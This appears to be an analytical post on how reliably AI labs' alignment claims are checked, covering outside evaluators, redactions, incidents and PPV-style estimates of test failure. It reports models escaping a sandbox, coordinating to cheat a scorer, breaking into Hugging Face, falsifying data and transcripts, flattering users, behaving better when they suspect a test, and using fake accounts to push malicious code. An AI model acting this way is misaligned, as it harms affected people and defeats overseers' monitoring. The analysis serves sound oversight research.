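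OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but agrees that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

I think the limits on conversations matter a good deal, because evaluators can only request tests they know about, and an employee may be the only person who knows that a particular test exists.

 

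### Who can redact, and what readers lose

Both labs let evaluators write their own conclusions but keep control over much of the evidence. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public part of its report will cover only released models. This gap is serious because a lab's newest models can do harm inside the company long before customers get them.

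Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, which is a useful safeguard. The rule on conversations with employees is stricter, because Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

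OpenAI also shaped the work before it signed the agreements. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before publication. Software companies often get a similar delay when someone finds a security flaw, and the delay can protect users. But if the published report covers only the repaired system, readers may not learn how well the company's own tests had worked.

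METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the effect of redaction most clearly. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

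METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that is the kind of evidence readers gain most from seeing themselves.

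Redactions were less extensive a year earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage and found them justified on balance. After the November 2026 report, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the omitted material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

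### Conclusions or evidence

Apollo Research has argued that an independent evaluator can make a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets, by examining sensitive material and reporting only its conclusion. Financial auditors do something similar. Apollo adds that evaluators who work with several developers can build expertise in detecting scheming, which individual developers have little commercial reason to acquire.

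Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, gives three reasons for publishing the evidence itself:

- Companies would learn how their rivals train and monitor models, in enough detail to try the methods themselves. Sharing this privately is difficult for legal and social reasons.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting safety standards.
- Outsiders could judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

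The disagreement depends largely on how settled the methods are. An auditor's one-page opinion is useful because auditors follow detailed rules, so another auditor with the same books should reach a similar view. Cotra points out that alignment has no settled methods and that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. An evaluator's conclusion therefore depends heavily on judgement, and her case for publishing the evidence seems stronger for now.

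Publication has drawbacks, though. Some details would help people misuse models, and others might speed up AI development, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid. If evaluators published every test prompt, a lab could end up training on them. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods without giving its prompts. A second evaluator could check the withheld evidence in confidence, which would at least show whether two teams reach the same conclusion.

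### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR takes no cash from AI labs but does accept free tokens, the units in which labs charge for using their models, and Gyges thinks these could be worth millions of dollars. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

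Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

There is some evidence that METR is independent of AI labs. METR says it relies on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a lab's money to survive. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic several times, most recently in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). There it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

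The best evidence for Gyges's worry about access comes from METR itself, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could have silently left the project before approving the use of its information. METR also wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, and this affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

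Leaving out weak or marginal claims is often good practice, but if evaluators do this mainly with unflattering claims, the report will be somewhat too favourable even though everything in it is true. METR stands by its conclusions. Its terms with the companies had already improved, since earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for their approval.

### Compared with drug reviewers

The published terms for METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI are detailed enough to compare with medicine.

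| Reviewer | Who pays | Who sees the raw data | Who may publish | Who can stop release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviewers | Taxpayers and company fees | The FDA, patient by patient | The FDA, without trade secrets | The FDA |
| Data monitoring committee | Usually the company | The committee, during the trial | Usually the company and the investigators | The committee can only recommend stopping the trial |
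| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides tokens | METR, for selected internal data | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | Transluce, for the models and records OpenAI approves | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models | OpenAI |

The AI evaluators look more financially independent than their medical counterparts. Drug companies' fees cover a large part of the FDA's work on new drugs, and companies usually pay the data monitoring committees that watch their drugs. But a company can't withhold its fee because it dislikes the FDA's decision, and it can't sell the drug without approval. METR and Transluce depend on the labs for access, though not for money.

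One part of Transluce's agreement somewhat resembles a data monitoring committee. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions there. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release over safety concerns. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and no regulator backs it. If the committee decided not to act on a bad result from an internal model, the agreement would prevent Transluce from publishing that result.

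## What happened when alignment results were checked later

Public accounts of later checks exist for only a few alignment results. The main cases involve different company claims, and only some are about a technique.

| Case | What the developer believed or reported | Evidence at the time | What came later | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The update was an improvement | Fixed tests and a trial with some users | OpenAI withdrew it within days for flattering users | Model |
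| Training against scheming, September 2025 | Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% | Tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research | Results on other models, in other tests | Technique |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | A sandbox would contain the models | OpenAI's own testing of the sandbox | The models got out | Safeguard around the model |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk, 2025–2026 | Risk was "very low", then "low" | Written arguments with many parts | METR agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | Risk |
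| Training with human feedback, 2022 | People prefer the resulting answers | Raters compared answers | Other developers got the same result | Technique |

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

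OpenAI had tested the update with fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at how they rated and used it.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

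The A/B test avoided the most obvious weakness of lab tests, since real users were asking their own questions in the real product. It still missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. User approval was a bad surrogate, so a larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

It is less clear which technique failed. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, a technique that worked stopped working because of the other changes, much as a safe drug can become dangerous when combined with another.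 But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that isolated the effect of each change.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative. That seems sensible, though one correct warning doesn't show that testers' hunches are reliable. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and if some testers felt uneasy about all of them, their warning about this one was weak evidence. Recording testers' impressions before each release would show how much weight they deserve.

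### Training against scheming

The GPT-4o tests didn't cover the behaviour that went wrong. OpenAI and Apollo Research did test for scheming when they tried to train models not to scheme, and they reported a large improvement.

In September 2025, researchers described training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of written principles against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in each. The researchers compared each model with and without the training, so their claim is about the effect of the training technique.

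The researchers also cautioned that some of the reduction might not carry over to real use. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. A few serious failures remained after the training.

The later evidence comes from different models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data 36% of the time in Apollo's 2026 test, compared with 0.4% for o3 in a different test. These rates are hard to compare because Sol's test may have been much more tempting, and OpenAI may not have trained Sol in the same way. Apollo gave little weight to GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result because the model so often suspected a test.

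We can't tell from this whether the original technique, which produced the thirtyfold reduction, works in deployment. To find out, OpenAI would need to train a current model with and without it and compare the two on real tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and mostly from each other, but they got online, exchanged messages without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

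Outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also examined what the models had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimated that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) took part in an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mostly seemed to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, while others refused.

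By OpenAI's account, there were several earlier signs:

- During a training run that contributed to the research model, the model increasingly probed the limits of its environment and sent messages it wasn't supposed to send. OpenAI measured this only afterwards.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. The people who led the response to a later security problem didn't know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.
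- In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed the weaknesses it knew of and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board. The company then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

Another warning sign was that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI now thinks that some models respond to a task they can't solve by trying riskier and riskier methods, and it is training them to stop or ask for help.

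OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most of the coding agents its staff used, but not in these tests. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion.

Unlike the GPT-4o case, this one involved misbehaviour that people had already seen. The late-May sighting could have prompted a wider search, but OpenAI had no clear rules about when to escalate such a concern or who could stop a run. Under rules it has since written, staff have 30 minutes to establish that one of the monitoring software's most severe alerts is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

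OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox in advance, and the incident clearly refuted that one result. The models escaped by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about. But a sandbox is a safeguard around a model, so its failure doesn't show that any particular alignment technique stopped working. The models also ran without many of the protections that customers' versions have.

The incident counts against the alignment of the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A well-aligned model shouldn't need a sandbox to keep it from doing that.

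The independent investigation confirms only part of this story. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' behaviour over about a week in July. The incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope, so the account of which warnings OpenAI missed comes from OpenAI itself. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, so the raw records needed checking too.

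### Incidents that turned up on a second search

In July 2026, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reported three cases of Claude getting into real systems without authorisation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR.

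Anthropic then searched much more widely. An automated first pass covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged ones. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This makes the count of four fairly convincing, at least for incidents that leave visible traces such as web addresses. However, the earlier count of three was corrected only because an outsider requested files.

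In all four incidents, an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. That makes its behaviour much easier to excuse than if it had knowingly attacked real companies. But Anthropic seems to have relied too heavily on this explanation at first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism of a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents reflected the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a claim it later backed away from.

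The fourth incident also shows that outside reviewers can miss a problem the company hasn't noticed, even if they see everything the company knows. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. The following month, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the assessment generally represented its evidence clearly, but asked for more analysis in places. Neither document could take the incident into account, because nobody had found it yet, though it might not have changed the rating.

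### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first used the rating "very low but not negligible" for the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with that rating in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as still "very low", though higher than before, and disclosed that it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

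In August 2026, the rating rose to "low". Anthropic based it on a more formal argument than before, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through claim by claim. The argument sorts misalignment into three kinds: the kind Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The total risk is then

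*R* = Σ *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *uᵢ*

where *p* is the probability that each kind of misalignment occurs, *h* is the harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that for each kind, at least one of these numbers is small.

The equation is true by definition, so the accuracy of its result depends on the estimates, which aren't independent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harmful planning or action without leaving signs. If that is wrong, its tests may have missed misalignment and its monitors may also miss the resulting harm. Suppose Anthropic puts *p* at 1% and *u* at 10%, but the true values for a model that is good at hiding are 10% and 50%. The risk would then be 50 times the estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims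 would fail if the first one did.

Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now, but he is unimpressed by the evidence, which comes from tests where models were bad at concealing their reasoning and actions. He calls "IN EVALS" "the new IN MICE", referring to the caveat biologists attach to results that may not hold in people. A model with strong covert abilities might also hide them from the test. He makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight routes to catastrophe. If the company designed its safeguards around those eight, its success in blocking them on paper is weak evidence that the safeguards would block a ninth.

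He also uses the incidents to challenge part of Anthropic's case, that it monitors its models and would notice if they behaved very badly. Anthropic didn't notice Claude entering real systems until it went back to look, after OpenAI's troubles.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it had moved to "low" because of greater uncertainty. It didn't present the higher rating as an admission that the earlier ones were wrong. The models had also changed, so a rating for Opus 4 in 2025 and one for Mythos 5 in 2026 can both be right.

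METR's researchers reviewed the argument in October, working only from the internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't remove anything or change their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

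This confirms the rating but not the reasons that matter most for alignment. If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, we learn almost nothing about whether its training worked. The reassurance also weakens as models improve. Similarly, reviewers might agree that a company's pill was harmless, but mainly because it contained so little of the drug.

Outside review has led to at least one correction. METR criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public version. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what changed, which they can't do for most alignment claims.

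### Results that held up

Training with human feedback has the best record of any alignment technique. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Other companies and academic groups have since got similar results with their own models, and hardly any drug has had its main effect reproduced by so many competitors. Some version of the method is now a standard part of building a chatbot.

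The claim that held up is fairly narrow, though. People prefer the answers of models trained with human feedback, and these models follow instructions much better. Users in the A/B test liked even the GPT-4o update. Claims that human feedback makes a model safe in general have held up less well. For example, researchers still found misaligned behaviour when they moved models from chat to agentic tasks.

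Clearer instructions, a much simpler intervention than anti-scheming training, did well in an outside test. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, more explicit instructions not to access the internet cut GPT-6 Astra's attacks on unrelated targets about thirtyfold, as large a reduction as the one reported for the training. The institute doesn't depend on selling the model, and it compared the same model with and without the clearer instructions, so this is good evidence that the instructions caused the improvement. It is less certain that they would work as well on real systems, because Astra often suspected that the targets weren't real.

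The institute's tests of Claude may include another success. In the summer of 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

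Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models improved. Their training could be better, or they could be better at telling when they are being tested. The rate for Mythos 5 comes from only 43 runs, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The improvement is still real in the sense that the same kind of test gave a better result, and it belongs in the record even though its cause is disputed.

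OpenAI has encouraging results for safeguards that weren't running during the Hugging Face incident. It built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it while working on the same kind of task. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. A separate system that reviews agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

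These results suggest that OpenAI's normal protections help a lot, which is relevant because the models had escaped without them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI ran all of the tests itself after the incident, and had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it was tested on the same incident used to improve it, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test.

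GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the incident, provides a partial check. Astra had a lower rate of serious flags than Sol in replayed coding tasks, and the difference persisted when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned being tested. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but it doesn't show that any single change in training caused the improvement.

Published defences against misuse have a poorer record, and independent researchers who retested them have often got past most of those they tried.

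### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

Dividing the failures by the total number of cases would give an almost meaningless failure rate, because people mostly hear about a technique again when something has gone wrong.

Suppose labs have used 100 techniques and 20 fail in deployment. Suppose also that half of the failures become public, but only 2% of the successes get a published follow-up. The public record would then contain 10 failures and about 2 successes, which looks like a failure rate of over 80%. If 60 of the 100 failed instead, the record would contain 30 failures and about 1 success, or 97%. The two records look similar even though the true failure rate is three times as high in the second case.

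The number of public failures isn't enough to work out how often alignment techniques fail, because labs don't publish how many they have tried. If half of failures become public, thirty public failures could come from 100 techniques of which 60% failed, or from 300 of which 20% failed.

Some failures also stay hidden, which biases the record in the other direction. The sycophantic GPT-4o annoyed many people within two days, and Hugging Face noticed a break-in. But a technique that has no effect won't draw attention this way, and without an equivalent of a Phase III trial, the lab may keep using it for years.

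Few deliberate checks exist that could correct for these biases. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers: four on training with human feedback, three on safety testing, two on models' internal workings and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, so the researchers weren't simply overconfident.

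This was a pilot for a larger, preregistered study of at least 30 papers, and one person did all the coding. With ten papers, the true share that cite an independent check could be as high as 27.8%. The pilot shows that researchers seldom have outside confirmation when they publish. A paper can't cite a check done after it appears, so the pilot doesn't show how many of the ten claims have been tested since, or how many would be confirmed.

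Many claims are too vague to score, as Cotra points out. "Most aligned model to date" could be true on one test and false on another, and "low" risk has no agreed meaning.

Even precise numbers wouldn't help much with the rarest outcomes. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe over a year and "very low" meant 0.1%, a year without a catastrophe would be 99% likely under the first rating and 99.9% likely under the second. So if Anthropic's rating were off by a factor of ten in either direction, an uneventful year would give outsiders almost no reason to suspect it.

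## Estimating how often a lab-validated technique will fail

We can't get a failure rate for alignment techniques from the public record, but we can calculate one from assumptions and see which of them affect the result most. All the inputs below are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for these techniques.

### The calculation

Say that a technique "passes" if the lab's tests show the benefit the lab was aiming for, and "works" if it delivers at least half of that benefit in deployment. The calculation needs three numbers:

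- *π*, the share of candidate techniques that work
- *s*, the chance that a working technique passes
- *f*, the chance that a non-working technique passes

The positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a technique which passed really works, is then

PPV = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

and the failure rate among techniques that passed is 1 − PPV.

Suppose a lab tries 100 techniques and 20 of them work. Its tests pass 80% of the working ones, which is 16, and 20% of the other 80, which is also 16. Of the 32 techniques that pass, half will fail in deployment. The table shows how the PPV changes with *π* and *f* if *s* stays at 80%.

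| Share of candidates that work | PPV if 10% of non-working ones pass | PPV if 20% pass | PPV if 40% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 31% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% | 67% |

The chance that a working technique passes affects the PPV less than the false-pass rate does. If the lab's tests passed every working technique rather than 80% of them, the PPV would rise only from 50% to 56%. Halving the false-pass rate instead would raise it to 67%.

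This estimate crudely sorts techniques into those that work and those that fail. A technique that delivers 49% of the intended benefit counts as a failure, though it is almost as useful as one that delivers 51%, so some of the failures would still do some good. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) discusses the same problem in biomedical research, where the usual calculation treats every hypothesis as either true or false.

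### Which inputs the drug record can inform

Drug trials offer some guidance on the false-pass rate. In Citeline's data, 280 of every 1,000 drugs that enter Phase II pass it. By the rough estimate given earlier, 28% of those 280, or about 78, then fail because they don't work well enough. If the other 202 all work, and Phase II passes 80% of working drugs, then about 252 of the original 1,000 worked. Phase II therefore passed 78 of the 748 that didn't work, a false-pass rate of about 10%. If Phase II passes only half of the working drugs, the rate is 13%.

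Most alignment tests are less realistic than Phase II trials, and many lack a control group, so 10% is probably optimistic for them and 20% isn't a harsh assumption.

Neither attrition nor the pass rate reveals a test's false-pass rate. *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) gives an example in which a trial succeeds 39% of the time regardless of how well its result predicts the drug's value. The lab above passes 32% of its techniques. If it picked 32% at random instead, its pass rate would be the same, but 80% of the techniques it passed would fail.

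The drug record doesn't help us estimate *π*. The genomics study *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* uses the same formula and derives *π* from gene counts. It assumes that about 100 of our 20,000 protein-coding genes play a causal role in any one disease, so a randomly chosen gene has a 1 in 200 chance of being causal. With 80% power and a 5% false-pass rate, 92.6% of positive preclinical findings would then be false. The study also considers 1,000 causal genes per disease, for which the same formula gives 54%.

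Nobody can count the possible alignment techniques in this way, and researchers don't choose them at random. The 20% is a guess for techniques that try something new. For a small adjustment to a method that already works, such as training with human feedback, 50% or more seems reasonable.

### What AI tests suggest about false passes

The most direct evidence on false passes comes from models with planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

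The investigator named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied text fragments for the target to continue. It therefore missed the fault in 42% to 64% of runs. If a lab used an audit like this to check whether a technique had removed a hidden fault, and the other inputs stayed at 20% and 80%, then between 68% and 76% of the techniques that passed would fail.

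Those figures are probably too pessimistic for most techniques. A lab usually knows which fault it is trying to remove, while the investigator had to work that out. The investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget. On the other hand, *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. Planting the faults differently might therefore have produced very different miss rates.

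The comparison by Williams and colleagues gives another rough guide. OpenAI's existing tests predicted the direction of a change in misbehaviour in 7 of 13 cases, and deployment simulation did so in 12. If tests of alignment techniques were right at these rates, whether or not the technique works, a technique with a 20% chance of working would have a 23% chance after passing the existing tests and a 75% chance after passing the simulation. These rates may not hold for alignment techniques, but the results suggest that making tests more realistic can matter more than other improvements a lab might make.

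### Adding bias

So far the calculation assumes that the lab reports its tests faithfully. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added a term for cases where it doesn't. His *u* is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because of flaws in the design, analysis or presentation. Some of the failed tests then become passes:

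- a working technique passes with probability *s* + *u*(1 − *s*)
- a non-working one passes with probability *f* + *u*(1 − *f*)

Techniques that don't work fail more tests, so the bias helps them more. The next table starts from the 50% case and also shows the PPV for a perfect test, which would pass every working technique and no others if the lab reported its results faithfully.

| Bias (*u*) | PPV with the original test | PPV with a perfect test |
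|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 42% | 71% |
| 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 27% | 33% |

The last column follows a formula that Ioannidis (2007) gave in a later exchange. If *R* is the ratio of working to non-working candidates and *u* is the bias, the PPV can't exceed 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*), so it can pass 50% only if *u* is smaller than *R*. If 20 of every 100 techniques work, *R* is 0.25, and a lab with a bias above 0.25 would be wrong about most of the techniques it endorsed, however good its tests were.

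The statisticians Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that the bias term in Ioannidis's model makes almost any evidence look weak. They pointed out that even 10% bias, which Ioannidis treats as minimal, greatly reduces what a study can show, and that his examples count a result with a *p*-value of 0.001 as no better than one at 0.05. Ioannidis replied that his equations work with any *p*-value and that the rates at which later studies refute earlier ones fit his model better than a model without bias.

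His reply doesn't fully answer the objection. In a study with 80% power and no bias, a positive result at the 0.001 level multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 800. With 10% bias, it multiplies them by about 8, hardly more than the 5.7 for a result at the 0.05 level with the same bias. This reduction is too harsh if the bias comes from trying several analyses and reporting the best, because a researcher would need a great many attempts to get such an extreme result by luck. It is about right if the flaw produces strong results as easily as weak ones, as it does when a model recognises a test and can behave perfectly in all 10,000 runs. A huge improvement on a recognisable test therefore deserves much less trust than its *p*-value suggests.

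The false-pass rate and the bias term also overlap. An unrealistic test could count towards either, and anyone who counts it in both will overestimate the failure rate. If *u* is 16%, a test that would pass 76% of working techniques and 5% of the others without bias ends up with the 80% and 20% pass rates in the original example. The 50% figure can therefore describe a mediocre test that a lab reported faithfully, or a good test that it reported with moderate bias.

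### What a second test adds

Each test that a technique passes multiplies the odds that it works by *s*/*f*. In the original example, the odds start at 20 to 80, and passing the lab's test multiplies them by 80%/20% = 4, which makes them even. Suppose the lab then runs a second test that passes 80% of the remaining working techniques and 5% of the remaining non-working ones. Passing this test multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the PPV from 50% to 94%.

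That depends on the second test catching non-working techniques that passed the first. If both tests use invented scenarios that models can recognise, a technique that teaches a model to behave well in such scenarios will probably pass both. If shared flaws like this let 60% of the non-working techniques that passed the first test also pass the second, the PPV rises only to 57%, even after two tests.

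A second test can even do harm, as Scannell and Bosley found in their model of drug discovery when the second test agreed closely with the first but predicted the final outcome poorly. For example, techniques that just teach a model to recognize tests might pass a similar second test 70% of the time, while techniques with a real but modest benefit pass it 60% of the time. The PPV would then fall from 50% to 46%.

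They also compared one good test with several weaker ones, assuming that one candidate in ten was good. With a single test whose correlation with the outcome was 0.9, a company had to screen 14 candidates for each good one it found. With two tests in a row at 0.7 each, it had to screen 33, and with three at 0.6 each, it had to screen 70. The single test also had the highest PPV. Each extra test also rejects some good candidates, so two tests that each pass 80% of working techniques would keep only about 13 of the original 20.

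Repeating a study also helps only if readers know the results of every attempt. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, considered ten studies of the same hypothesis, each with 80% power, in a field with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. If at least three of the ten are positive, the hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true. If readers know only that at least one was positive, their formula puts that chance at 20%. The calculation assumes no bias, and they warn that researchers often repeat a study loosely and select what to report, which produces "pseudo" replication.

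A useful second test of an alignment technique would therefore differ from the first in the ways that matter most. If the first was an automated audit, another audit with new scenarios would mostly check whether the first result was luck. Replaying real coding tasks with and without the technique would also check whether the benefit depends on invented scenarios. An outside team could add a further check by choosing its own measure.

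### Where alignment testing has an advantage

AI labs can repeat tests much more cheaply than drug companies, but repetition mainly removes false passes caused by chance. If chance accounts for 5 percentage points of a 20% false-pass rate, removing all of it would raise the PPV from 50% to 57%.

Labs can also look inside a model far more completely than a drug developer can read a patient's biology. So far this has helped less than one might hope. In tests on the easiest group of models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or changing activations raised the investigator's success rate from about 40% to 47%. On models that had learned their fault from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. One tool, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. This was partly because the investigator often failed to use good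 evidence, so a more capable one might benefit more from the tools.

A lab can quickly correct a failure it knows about. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days, while the FDA has often taken years to withdraw a cancer drug. Fast correction limits how long a failure lasts, but it doesn't make techniques fail less often.

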